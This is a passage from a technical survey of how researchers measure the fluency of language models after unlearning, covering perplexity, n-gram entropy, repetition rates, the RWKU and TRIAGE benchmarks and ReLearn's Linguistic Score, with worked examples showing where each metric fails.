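A larger test with a newer reference model had a similar result. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make eight models write about 60 concepts. They generated 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and concept. They computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used a larger OLMo2 model to rate fluency from 0 to 2. Human raters gave the same score as the larger model in 1,004 of 1,188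 cases.

Across the 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was 0. For type-token ratio, which is distinct-token share computed on words, it was 0.81. Five sample texts show how perplexity goes wrong in both directions:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a food | 5.15 |
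| A statement about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop gets the lowest perplexity, and a short, correct but unusual question gets the highest. Loops only partly explain the zero correlation, because fine-tuned models often wrote short, ornate sentences that were fluent but hard to predict.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, though less so for judging individual texts. Their own result gives little support for using it to compare models, because the correlation of 0 comes from averages for each combination of model and method. Papers on unlearning usually compare methods by such averages.

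The high correlation for type-token ratio also calls for some caution, because the judge's instructions list repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0, which favours any measure of repetition. Successful steering also tended to make models repeat the target concept, so repetition was the main damage to detect. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage.

*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) likewise reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping output and recommends using other measures as well. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of measure for written explanations of AI predictions:

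Fluency-Diversity Rate = (distinct share of two-word sequences)² / ln(perplexity)

Higher scores are better. With the outside model's invented perplexities from the previous section, LOOP scores 0.005, SALAD 0.14, FALSE and LEAK 0.57, and REFUSAL 0.62. The formula ranks these answers sensibly and penalises both kinds of broken text. But the logarithm in the denominator approaches zero as perplexity approaches 1. If a collapsed model scored its own output and gave every "at" a probability of 0.999, LOOP would get 2.8, higher than all the readable answers. The formula therefore still needs an undamaged reference model.

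### From these tests to unlearned models

None of these experiments used unlearned models. The basic mechanism should still apply to them, because a reference model computes perplexity from only the text and perhaps the question. Twenty "at"s get the same perplexity whether a researcher typed them or a model produced them after GA. The "at" loop in *ReLearn* has a perplexity of 1.30, very close to the 1.3 in the worked example.

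The size of the effect will differ in unlearned models. Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues added repetition to the end of good text, whereas a collapsed model may loop from its first word, which would lower perplexity further. Partial loops may be a greater practical problem because they are harder to notice. In He and colleagues' test, repetition made up only about a third of a paragraph after thirty added copies, but perplexity had fallen by more than half on average. Such a text would have passed the ByteDance "NM" rule.

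The correlations from the steering experiments are even less transferable, because they depend on how the models fail. If an unlearning method mostly produced strings of unrelated words, perplexity could track fluency well and type-token ratio could miss the damage entirely. Steering resembles RMU more than GA because RMU also works on internal activations, but unlike steering, RMU permanently changes the model's weights. How often a damaged model loops also depends on how the evaluator generates the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues explain that always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding) favours loops, because each repetition makes the next one more likely, while random sampling gives the model a chance to break out. The same unlearned model could therefore get a lower average perplexity under greedy decoding because it loops more often.

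## The unlearned model's perplexity on ordinary text

Corpus perplexity avoids the problem with loops, because the unlearned model is scored on human-written text rather than its own output. The text is the same before and after unlearning, so any change in the score comes from the model. A model that predicted "at" everywhere would have very high perplexity, because "at" is rarely the next word.

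Corpus perplexity measures how well the model predicts good text, which is easier than producing it. During the measurement, the model is given the correct preceding words at every position, even where its own prediction was wrong. When it generates text, a bad token becomes part of the context for the next one, and one mistake can start a loop. A model with low corpus perplexity may therefore still generate poor text.

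Papers still report the unlearned model's perplexity on ordinary text as a measure of fluency. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents log perplexity on 1,000 educational web pages as an analysis of model fluency. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* calls its perplexity ratio a fluency check.

### Higher perplexity with steady benchmark scores

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) found reason to distrust this measure in one of the first studies of unlearning in language models, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They used GA to remove memorised passages from GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They unlearned 32 passages of 200 tokens at a time and stopped when the model reproduced them no better than text it had never seen. They averaged the results over five random sets of passages.

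They then measured perplexity on 500 samples each from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, the mixed collection used to train GPT-Neo. They also tested the models on nine multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks and on four dialogue tasks, which they scored by the word overlap between the model's reply and a reference reply.

| GPT-Neo size | WikiText perplexity | Pile perplexity | Average of nine benchmarks | Dialogue score |
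|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 38.3 → 1,986.1 | 17.8 → 577.6 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 18.6 → 26.8 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.2 → 21.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

In the smallest model, every measure got worse. In the two larger models, perplexity rose by between 31 and 72 per cent, while the benchmark average hardly changed. The rise also depended on the corpus, and for the largest model it was 72 per cent on the Pile but 31 per cent on WikiText. Percentage rises measured on different corpora are therefore hard to compare.

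Jang and colleagues suggest that GA "softens" the model's predictions by spreading probability more evenly over the vocabulary, usually without changing which token is most probable. Suppose that the correct next word has a probability of 0.6 and its closest rival 0.2, and that unlearning halves both. The correct word is still the most probable as long as no other word overtakes it. If this happened at every position, perplexity would double, but a model that always picks its most probable token would write the same text. Multiple-choice scores would also stay the same, because they depend on which answer gets the highest probability. On this account, the rise in perplexity does not mean that the model has become worse.

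Jang and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores, rather than measured, that the top token had not changed. Their individual runs suggest that it changed more than the averages indicate. In one run with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average was 49.8 before and after unlearning, but accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 57.4 to 67.5 per cent, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 56.6 to 51.5 per cent. The model's top prediction for the last word must therefore have changed in at least a tenth of the LAMBADA passages. In the same run, the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 5.8.

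Corpus perplexity can also understate how much a model's writing has worsened. Jang and colleagues reported results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at an earlier stopping point, when its dialogue score was 11.6. Further unlearning lowered that score to 8.5 and raised WikiText perplexity from 20.3 to 26.8, but Pile perplexity barely changed, rising from 15.6 to 15.8. The dialogue score is a crude measure based on word overlap, and a readable reply on the wrong subject would also score badly, so the drop doesn't prove that the text was broken.

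### A comparison with uniform guessing

If GA only flattens the model's predictions, perplexity can rise no higher than the size of the vocabulary, which is the perplexity of a model that gives every token the same probability. GPT2-XL, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the limit on its log perplexity is the natural logarithm of 50,257, or 10.82. A log perplexity above that means that the model gives the correct tokens less probability, on average, than random guessing would.

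Wang, Wu and colleagues provide figures for this comparison from tests of methods for removing thousands of facts at once from GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their method, LAW, changes selected weight matrices that are thought to store facts. They compared it with several others, including SeUL, which applies GA only to the words that state the fact, such as "French" in a sentence about someone's mother tongue. GPT2-XL could initially reproduce 1,212 of the facts in the zsRE dataset, 3,680 in CounterFactual and 26,896 in Wiki-Latest.

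| Log perplexity on web pages | zsRE | CounterFactual | Wiki-Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, original | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| GPT2-XL, LAW | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| GPT2-XL, SeUL | 2.69 | 10.82 | 96.95 |
| GPT-J, original | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| GPT-J, LAW | 2.32 | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| GPT-J, SeUL | 2.34 | 2.33 | 121.94 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms give the most plausible values, with a perplexity of about 14 for the original GPT2-XL. Base 10 would give about 460, which is far too high for ordinary web pages, and base 2 would give about 6, which is very low for a model of this age. The comparison with uniform guessing is calculated here from the published values and is not one they make.

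After SeUL on CounterFactual, GPT2-XL's log perplexity matched that of a uniform distribution to two decimal places, but its predictions were not uniform. It still predicted the last word correctly in 29 per cent of LAMBADA passages, down from 51 per cent, whereas a uniform model would almost never be right. The size of that drop also shows that unlearning did more than flatten the distribution, because flattening alone would have left the top token unchanged.

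The exact match may therefore be a coincidence. Slight uncertainty everywhere can produce the same average as complete failure in some places. For example, a model could average 10.82 by predicting 80 per cent of tokens about as well as before, at a negative log probability of 3 each, and the rest at about 42 each. Plain GA on the zsRE facts produced a similar mixture in GPT2-XL. Its perplexity on the last words of LAMBADA passages exceeded ten billion, but it still got 11 per cent of them right.

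The model is confidently wrong on Wiki-Latest, where its log perplexity of 96.95 is too high to be explained by flattened predictions. The correct token had a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴², whereas uniform guessing would give it about 2 × 10⁻⁵. On average, the model's raw score for its highest-scoring token must have exceeded the score for the correct one by at least 86, which is 96.95 minus 10.82, the log perplexity of uniform guessing.

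Other tests also showed this broad damage. After SeUL on Wiki-Latest, GPT2-XL got no LAMBADA passages right, and its accuracy on two sets of mostly four-way multiple-choice questions was 26 and 23 per cent, about chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that SeUL's sample answers were usually nonsense. But we can't predict from perplexity alone whether a model will repeat itself or string unrelated words together, because perplexity doesn't measure which wrong tokens gained probability.

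A low value can also mean that little unlearning took place. GPT-J's log perplexity after SeUL on CounterFactual was 2.33, almost the same as the original model's, but the model still answered 54 per cent of the facts it was supposed to forget.

### Perplexity ratios for different kinds of text

Perplexity on a single general corpus doesn't show where the damage occurred. TRIAGE, an evaluation framework published in September 2026, computes the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before it on three kinds of text: text on the forgotten subject, text on related subjects that the model should still know, and general text from WikiText. A ratio near 1 on the related and general text counts as preserved fluency. A rise in perplexity on the forgotten subject is compatible with successful unlearning. TRIAGE then classifies methods by how much they change the model's sensitivity to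 small weight changes, and uses the perplexity ratio only as a supplementary check.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer one answer to another. SPUL trains a hidden prompt that goes before every input. Obliviate, another method, barely changed this model. The last column is the relative fall in accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related subjects.

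| Method | Ratio, forget-set text | Ratio, related text | Ratio, WikiText | Accuracy lost on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0% |
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 | 27.9% |
| NPO | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 16.4% |
| DPO | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1.0 | 6.6% |
| GA | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 57.4% |
| SPUL | 10³³ | 10³³ | 10²⁹ | 59.0% |

WikiText perplexity identifies the methods that damaged the whole model. Four of the twelve methods in the study had a WikiText ratio of about 100 or more, and those four also lost much of their accuracy on general questions. GA's largest ratio on Zephyr-7B was around 10¹¹². *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* treats ratios of this size only as a rough sign of whether the model can still predict a kind of text at all.

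Among the other methods, WikiText perplexity would misleadingly rank Obliviate, with a ratio of 1.7, as more harmful than NPO or DPO, even though the models unlearned with NPO and DPO had almost completely lost the ability to predict the biology and programming text they were supposed to retain. The limit from uniform guessing applies here as well. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and no original perplexity can be below 1, so flattening alone could not produce a ratio above about 10⁵. RMU's values stay under that limit, but those for NPO and DPO exceed it by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

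It is less clear what those huge ratios mean for a user. DPO raised perplexity on related text by a factor of 10²⁸ but lowered accuracy on related questions by only 6.6 per cent. Perplexity was measured on longer passages and accuracy on short multiple-choice questions, so the damage may depend on how closely the input resembles the unlearning data. It's also possible that the model can still rank four given answers correctly but can no longer write a sentence on the subject. The ratio involves no generated text, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

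### Damage limited to forget-set questions

General text contains little about any one forgotten subject, so a collapse on that subject barely affects the average. Suppose that one token in a thousand of a web corpus concerns the forgotten subject, and that the negative log probability of those tokens rises from 2.66 to 96.95 while the rest stay the same. Average log perplexity then rises by about 0.09, to 2.75. GPT2-XL's value after LAW on Wiki-Latest is also 2.75. An evaluator with only that number couldn't tell a slight loss of confidence everywhere from total failure on one subject. If the subject accounted for only one token in ten thousand, perplexity would rise by less than 1 per cent.

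Testing on forget-set text doesn't solve this. Two models could give the same low probability to the true sentence about Mara Velin and Tartu, while one answers the question with LOOP and the other with FALSE.

Jang and colleagues prompted a model with the first 100 tokens of a forget-set passage, the introduction to an artist's blog. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the rest of the passage. Afterwards, it repeated variations of "I've been working on it for a while now" until the end of the sample. They used greedy decoding, which makes such loops more likely even in undamaged models, so unlearning may not be the only cause. But perplexity on Wikipedia articles would not have revealed the loop, because measuring it doesn't require the model to generate a continuation of that passage.

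The limitation is most obvious when unlearning leaves the model's weights unchanged. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that operates while the model generates text. If a classifier decides that a question concerns the forget set, the filter blocks the forbidden phrases and any word too similar in meaning to them. The underlying model's corpus perplexity is the same before and after, but only because the calculation leaves out the filter. Deng and colleagues argue that the unchanged weights ensure fluent text, but the filtered answers may still be awkward, since the filter can remove words that would have completed a sentence naturally. An evaluator has to examine those answers to find out.

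## N-gram entropy and repetition rates: the RWKU benchmark

A direct way to check a model's answers for loops is to count how often word sequences repeat. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. "Mara Velin was" is a 3-gram, and it contains two 2-grams, "Mara Velin" and "Velin was". A text of N tokens has N − n + 1 n-grams, because a new one starts at every token except the last n − 1.

Two scores use these counts:

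repetition rate = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

n-gram entropy = −Σ f log₂ f

Here f is an n-gram's share of all the n-grams in the text, and the sum runs over the different n-grams. The entropy is in bits. If the whole text consists of one repeated n-gram, f is 1 and the entropy is 0. If the text has M n-grams and all are different, the entropy is log₂ M, the maximum for M n-grams. A fluent text should therefore have a low repetition rate and a high entropy. Neither formula uses a language model, so the scores aren't affected by language models' tendency to copy earlier text, which gives loops a low perplexity.

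In the examples, the entropy columns use pairs and triples of words, and the repetition rate uses sequences of four words.

| Specimen | Two-word entropy | Three-word entropy | Four-word repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| SALAD | 4.25 | 4.17 | 0 |
| FALSE | 4.25 | 4.17 | 0 |
| LEAK | 4.25 | 4.17 | 0 |
| REFUSAL | 2.81 | 2.58 | 0 |

LOOP's 17 four-word sequences are all the same, so its repetition rate is 16/17. SALAD, FALSE and LEAK each have 19 different word pairs and 18 different triples, so their scores are identical. REFUSAL has only eight words, which make seven pairs and six triples. Its entropy is the highest possible for a text of that length, but still well below SALAD's.

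Unlike distinct-token share, n-gram entropy can change when word order changes. This sensitivity doesn't help detect word salad, because shuffling words tends to raise entropy. If "of the" occurs five times in a 100-word passage and all other word pairs occur once, the two-word entropy is 6.51 bits. Shuffling that breaks up all five occurrences without creating new repeats raises it to 6.63 bits.

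Entropy is much better than perplexity at detecting a loop that starts partway through an answer. A hundred words without a repeated pair have a two-word entropy of 6.63 bits. Adding "at" a hundred times to the end lowers the entropy to 4.34 bits but would improve perplexity.

### From dialogue to model editing

The entropy formula entered this literature as a measure of variety in chatbot replies. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, wanted dialogue models to stop giving bland replies such as "I don't know". They objected that the share of distinct tokens ignores how evenly the tokens are spread. In a 100-token text with two distinct tokens, the share is 0.02 whether each occurs 50 times or one occurs once and the other 99 times. The entropy is 1 bit in the even case and about 0.08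 bits in the uneven one.

They reported an entropy of four-word sequences of 9.57 for human replies from the discussion site Reddit and 6.81 for their baseline model. They defined the metric for a single sentence, but these values are too high for one sentence. The longest sentence in the Reddit data had 53 tokens, so it contained 50 four-word sequences and its entropy could be at most 5.64 bits. They must have pooled the sequences from many replies. Pooling makes sense for detecting blandness, because a model that answers every question with the same sentence gets a low pooled entropy even if the sentence contains no repetition.

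Higher entropy did not reliably mean better replies. On the Reddit data, human judges found a model with an entropy of 7.86 and another with 7.14 about equally informative, preferring the lower-entropy model 50.5 per cent of the time.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) turned n-gram entropy into a fluency score. The paper introduces ROME, a method that inserts a new fact into a model by changing one of its weight matrices. To check for damage, the paper averages the entropies of two- and three-word sequences in text the edited model generates. This average drops when the text is repetitive.

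The score did fall sharply in some cases of severe damage. GPT2-XL scored 626.6 before editing, 621.9 after ROME, and 383.0 after a competing editor called KE-CF. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered GPT-J from 621.8 to 387.8. KE, a related version of KE-CF, scored 586.6. One of KE's printed samples, after an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, repeats the word "medicine" over and over.

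*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* asked fifteen volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning, over 50 inserted facts. The two methods had nearly the same entropy score on GPT2-XL, 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning, but the volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. The paper concludes that its other metrics had missed this loss of fluency.

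A later editing paper, *See the Unseen* (2024), is more critical. It points out that the entropy score rewards texts with more diverse words and calls this "definitely not the Fluency in our common sense." The criticism favors the paper's own method, which had a much lower entropy score than its rivals. But the table of specimens supports the objection, since SALAD gets the same score as two readable sentences.

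### Weights and scale

Fluency scores in the hundreds appear to be entropies in bits multiplied by 100. An entropy of 626.6 bits would require more different sequences than there are atoms in the universe. Dividing by 100 gives 6.27 bits, equivalent to 77 equally common sequences, which is reasonable for a paragraph. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) supports this reading, because it reports fluency on RWKU as 6.922, while scores in the original benchmark paper are around 700.

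*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), another paper on editing, gives the weights as 2/3 for two-word entropy and 4/3 for three-word entropy, and describes the result as a weighted sum. These weights add up to 2, so the sum would be twice the weighted average. GPT2-XL's 6.27 would then correspond to an average entropy of only 3.1 bits, or about nine equally common sequences, which is implausibly few for freely generated text.

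The likely explanation is that the usual calculation multiplies the entropies by 2/3 and 4/3 and then takes the mean of the two products. The effective weights are then 1/3 and 2/3:

score = 100 × ( ⅓ · H₂ + ⅔ · H₃ )

where H₂ and H₃ are the two- and three-word entropies. This is an inference from the size of the published scores, but it also fits the description "weighted average" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. On this scale, LOOP scores 0, REFUSAL 266, and SALAD, FALSE and LEAK 420 each.

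### The effect of answer length

A longer text can contain more distinct sequences, so the highest possible score rises with length. The following values apply to answers in which no pair or triple occurs twice.

| Tokens in the answer | Highest two-word entropy | Highest three-word entropy | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.81 | 2.58 | 266 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 420 |
| 50 | 5.61 | 5.58 | 559 |
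| 100 | 6.63 | 6.61 | 662 |
| 200 | 7.64 | 7.63 | 763 |
| 500 | 8.96 | 8.96 | 896 |

Doubling an answer's length adds about 100 points to its score. If one evaluator cuts answers off at 100 tokens and another at 200, the same undamaged model could score almost 100 points higher in the second test. Scores are therefore comparable only if the token limits match, and even then a model that tends to stop early will get a lower score.

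Length can also hide repetition. If a model writes the twenty words of FALSE ten times in a row, the text has 20 different pairs, each about equally common, and scores 432, slightly better than the 420 for a single copy. The four-word repetition rate does reflect the repetition, rising from 0 for one copy to 0.90 for ten.

Dividing each entropy by its maximum for the answer's length would remove most of this effect. REFUSAL and FALSE would then both score 1 and the tenfold copy would score about 0.57, but SALAD would still score 1.

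### RWKU's results

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for methods that remove knowledge of famous people from language models. It has 13,131 test questions about 200 people, such as Stephen King, about whom language models have already learned a lot. The unlearning method receives only the person's name and the original model, with no text to forget. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model write descriptions of each person and used these as the forget set.

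The RWKU experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. Each model unlearned one person at a time, and the results are averages over 100 people. Besides GA, NPO and DPO, the experiments included rejection tuning (RT), which trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the person, and in-context unlearning (ICU), which only instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The table covers ICU and the versions of the other methods that update all the model's weights.

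| Method | Recall on forget-set questions, Llama 3 (lower is better) | Trivia score, Llama 3 | Fluency, Llama 3 | Fluency, Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 53.5 | 705.8 | 705.8 |
| ICU | 12.8 | 48.2 | 705.0 | 712.7 |
| GA | 41.9 | 52.5 | 705.1 | 697.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 41.2 | 712.2 | 691.5 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 25.8 | 725.9 | 704.3 |
| RT | 33.1 | 59.3 | 588.1 | 693.7 |

Most of the differences in fluency are small. The two original models have exactly the same score, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, the changes for Phi-3 mean little. Jin and colleagues also fixed the random seed and gave no error bars, so a difference of ten points, or 0.1 bits, is hard to interpret.

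The only large drop is for RT on Llama 3. Its fluency score of 5.88 bits corresponds to about 59 equally common sequences, down from 133. Jin and colleagues suggest that training on a stock refusal may harm the model's ability to generate text. However, the score could fall this far without any broken text. "I do not know the answer" scores 2.11 bits, so the average would fall to 5.88 if the model gave this reply to 24 per cent of the prompts and answered the rest as before. It would also fall that far if every answer became slightly less than half as long.

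The trivia results favour the second explanation. RT had the highest trivia score of any method, higher even than the original model's, so it can't have been refusing questions indiscriminately. The trivia score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, so it tends to favour short answers. A model that had learned to answer briefly would score well on trivia and badly on entropy.

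DPO has the opposite pattern. Jin and colleagues used it to train the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person, and the model's trivia score fell by more than half. On Llama 3, DPO had the highest fluency score, about 20 points above the original model's. Longer or more varied answers would be enough to explain the rise, even if they were no better written.

Other results suggest that the score can miss serious damage. Jin and colleagues repeated GA with Wikipedia text as the forget set and measured the model's loss on passages about unrelated subjects. The loss rose from 230.4 to 766.2, so the model had become far worse at predicting those passages, but its fluency score fell only from 705.8 to 692.4. With LoRA, a lighter form of training that adds small matrices to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, the loss rose to 665.1 and the fluency score improved to 711.3.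 These results don't prove that the model's answers were bad, because a model that predicts existing text poorly doesn't necessarily repeat itself. They do show that the entropy score can stay steady when the model changes greatly.

The experiment is also a mild test of fluency because the model has to unlearn only one person. When Jin and colleagues unlearned several people at once, GA began to cause model collapse at 30 people.

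### Where the scored answers come from

RWKU (2024) measures fluency with AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for testing assistants. Jin and colleagues sampled 50 instructions for each person to be forgotten. The benchmark's code repository keeps the fluency prompts separate from the questions about the person.

Damage confined to forget-set answers therefore does not affect the fluency score. If a model answered every question about Stephen King with LOOP and every other question normally, its fluency score would remain 705.8. Its forgetting score would be perfect, because RWKU scores forget-set answers by ROUGE-L recall.

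In the editing research, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had models continue prompts about the subject of the edit, where damage was most likely to appear. RWKU applies the same formula to different prompts, so a good RWKU score is evidence only about the model's general writing. Jin and colleagues accordingly classify the fluency test as one of five tests of the model's remaining usefulness.

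There is no evidence that RWKU's single-person models were looping on forget-set questions. In Jin and colleagues' case study, ICU and RT usually led to refusals, while GA, DPO and NPO tended to produce wrong answers. No score in the benchmark distinguishes a wrong answer from a broken one, so a reader would have to look at the samples to know this.

The same formula would not work well on answers to the existing forget-set questions either. RWKU's prompts call for brief answers, and many correct answers are names. "Richard Bachman", Stephen King's pseudonym, contains one pair of words, so its two-word entropy is 0, the same as LOOP's. "Carrie", the title of his first novel, contains no pairs, so its two-word entropy is undefined. To test for loops on the forgotten subject, an evaluator would need to ask for longer answers, such as a short biography.

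### Later uses and direct counts of repetition

Later papers that use RWKU have mostly kept its fluency score. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) plots the score with the benchmark's other metrics after each of 200 rounds of training, which shows when a change in fluency begins. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) also applies the score to AlpacaEval and calls it a "fluency proxy", a more cautious name than RWKU's.

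*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (August 2026) compared four ways of rewarding models trained to unlearn by reinforcement learning. All four reduced the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones on RWKU's forget-set questions, but on separate test questions the models' behaviour ranged from giving broad answers that leaked little to refusing almost everything. The study also observed a trade-off between fluency and factuality under rewards for suppression or refusal, and considered it consistent with shorter or more cautious answers. RT's results in the original benchmark show the same pattern.

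The study also gives some idea of how much the score varies between people. For one reward, the median fluency over ten people was 6.922 bits, and the middle half of the results ran from 6.812 to 7.059. That spread is about 25 points on RWKU's usual scale, larger than most of the differences between methods in the table above. The comparison is only rough, because the models are different and averaging over 100 people reduces the noise.

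Repetition rates avoid the penalty for short answers. He and colleagues tested one on their random strings of common four-word phrases. The four-word repetition rate was 0.019 for real paragraphs and 0.539 for nonsense made from the ten most common phrases, so it detected nonsense that had scored better than the real text on perplexity. The rate fell to 0.199 with 50 phrases and 0.120 with 100, although the text was just as meaningless, because drawing from more phrases produces fewer repeats. With enough phrases, it would presumably approach the rate for real paragraphs.

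*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) measures repetition in responses to prompts about the changed knowledge, which RWKU does not. It gives the edited model the prompt used for the edit, generates a continuation and counts the repeated sequences of one to four words. After MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once, made 1,000 changes to a model, some continuations had counts of 114 to 183. An unlearning study could do the same with questions about the forgotten subject.

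If every occurrence after the first counts as a repeat, LOOP has 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 70 repeats and the other four specimens have none. REFUSAL is no longer at a disadvantage. But the count is a total, so it grows with length even in well-written answers. Dividing it by the number of sequences turns it back into a rate.

Repetition rates and n-gram entropies both depend on exact repetition, so a loop with slight variation can go undetected. One example is the counting loop "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor", which Gandikota and colleagues obtained from a damaged model. If each number is one token, no pair of tokens occurs twice, so the loop has the highest possible two- and three-word entropy for its length and a four-word repetition rate of 0.

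## A composite score: ReLearn's Linguistic Score

Counting repeated words detects loops, and perplexity under an undamaged model detects most word salad, so a score that combines the two might detect both. Xu and colleagues introduced such a score, the Linguistic Score (LS), along with their unlearning method ReLearn. They built it because perplexity had failed on their own models' answers. For example, the GA loop of 128 "at"s, the maximum answer length, had a perplexity of only 1.30.

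ReLearn's Linguistic Score combines perplexity with two older indices of vocabulary richness. The two indices come from research that measures how the vocabulary of Alzheimer's patients becomes less varied. Xu and colleagues saw a similar decline in the repetitive text of unlearned models.

### The three parts

Brunet's index compares the number of words in a text, N, with the number of different words, V:

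BI = N^(V^(−0.165))

Lower values mean a more varied vocabulary. If a text repeats a single word, V is 1, the exponent is 1 and the index equals the length of the text, so 128 "at"s have an index of 128. FALSE, with twenty different words, has an index of 6.2. In ordinary prose, the index rises slowly with length. A 100-word passage with 70 different words has an index of 9.8, compared with 100 for one word repeated 100 times.

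Honoré's statistic depends on V₁, the number of words that occur exactly once:

HS = 100 · ln N / (1 − V₁/V)

Higher values mean a richer vocabulary. *AgentSME for Simulating Diverse Communication Modes in Smart Education* (2025) uses the same formula to compare the output of AI agents and describes the measure as especially sensitive to rare or novel words.

LS converts each measure to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the harmonic mean:

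LS = HM( σ(−ln PPL), σ(−ln BI), σ(ln HS) )

Here PPL is perplexity, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The minus signs reverse perplexity and Brunet's index, so higher is better for all three parts. The harmonic mean of three numbers is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It stays close to the smallest number, so one very bad part is enough to lower the score.

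For the loop of 128 "at"s, the perplexity part is 1/(1 + 1.30), or 0.43, which is high. Brunet's index gives 1/129, or 0.008. Honoré's statistic is 485, which gives 485/486, or 0.998. The harmonic mean of the three is 0.023, and it is low only because of Brunet's index. The looping models in Xu and colleagues' results score 0.02 or 0.03.

### A simpler form of the formula

The sigmoid and the logarithm largely cancel each other, since σ(−ln x) equals 1/(1 + x). The harmonic mean then takes reciprocals, which brings back the original quantities:

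LS = 3 / (3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS)

Xu and colleagues write the score differently, but the two forms are equivalent if the logarithms are natural, and their published values fit that assumption.

The simpler form explains why an intact model gets only about 0.15. On KnowUnDo, the original model had an average perplexity of 8.60. With a Brunet's index of about 8, close to the value for one of its printed answers, the score is 3/19.6, or 0.15. Neither perplexity nor Brunet's index can fall below 1, so no model can score above 0.6. Normal answers can't reach even that limit. For example, a twenty-word sentence with no repeated words would score only about 0.29 if the model had predicted every word with certainty.

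Honoré's statistic has almost no effect on LS. Its term, 1/HS, is about 0.002 for the long loop and less than 0.001 for most readable answers, while the other terms add up to at least 5. LS therefore depends almost entirely on the sum of perplexity and Brunet's index.

The formula also doesn't treat extreme values as its designers intended. Xu and colleagues took logarithms because the measures span a wide range, and they wanted LS to respond more to large differences in language ability than to small ones. But the transformations cancel, so perplexity enters the score on its original scale, and doubling a very high perplexity halves LS.

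The table shows LS for the five specimens, using the perplexities invented for the outside model in the earlier section. Honoré's statistic includes a small adjustment, explained below, to prevent division by zero.

| Specimen | Perplexity | Brunet's index | Honoré's statistic | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 1.8 | 20.0 | 272 | 0.12 |
| SALAD | 1,000 | 6.2 | 2,996 | 0.003 |
| FALSE | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2,996 | 0.20 |
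| LEAK | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2,996 | 0.20 |
| REFUSAL | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2,079 | 0.24 |

LS ranks all three readable answers above both broken ones, which neither perplexity nor n-gram entropy does. It does not penalize REFUSAL for its length. LOOP's score of 0.12 is less reassuring, because it is slightly higher than the 0.11 that an undamaged model scored on TOFU.

### Which model computes the perplexity

SALAD's low score depends entirely on the scoring model. A damaged model might assign high probability to its own word salad, giving it a perplexity of 5, and LS would then be 0.21.

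Xu and colleagues probably had each model score the perplexity of its own text. In one of their examples, the original model and the ReLearn model gave exactly the same answer to a TOFU question about an author's parents, but the perplexities were 16.62 and 17.72, respectively. A single outside model would have given both copies the same value.

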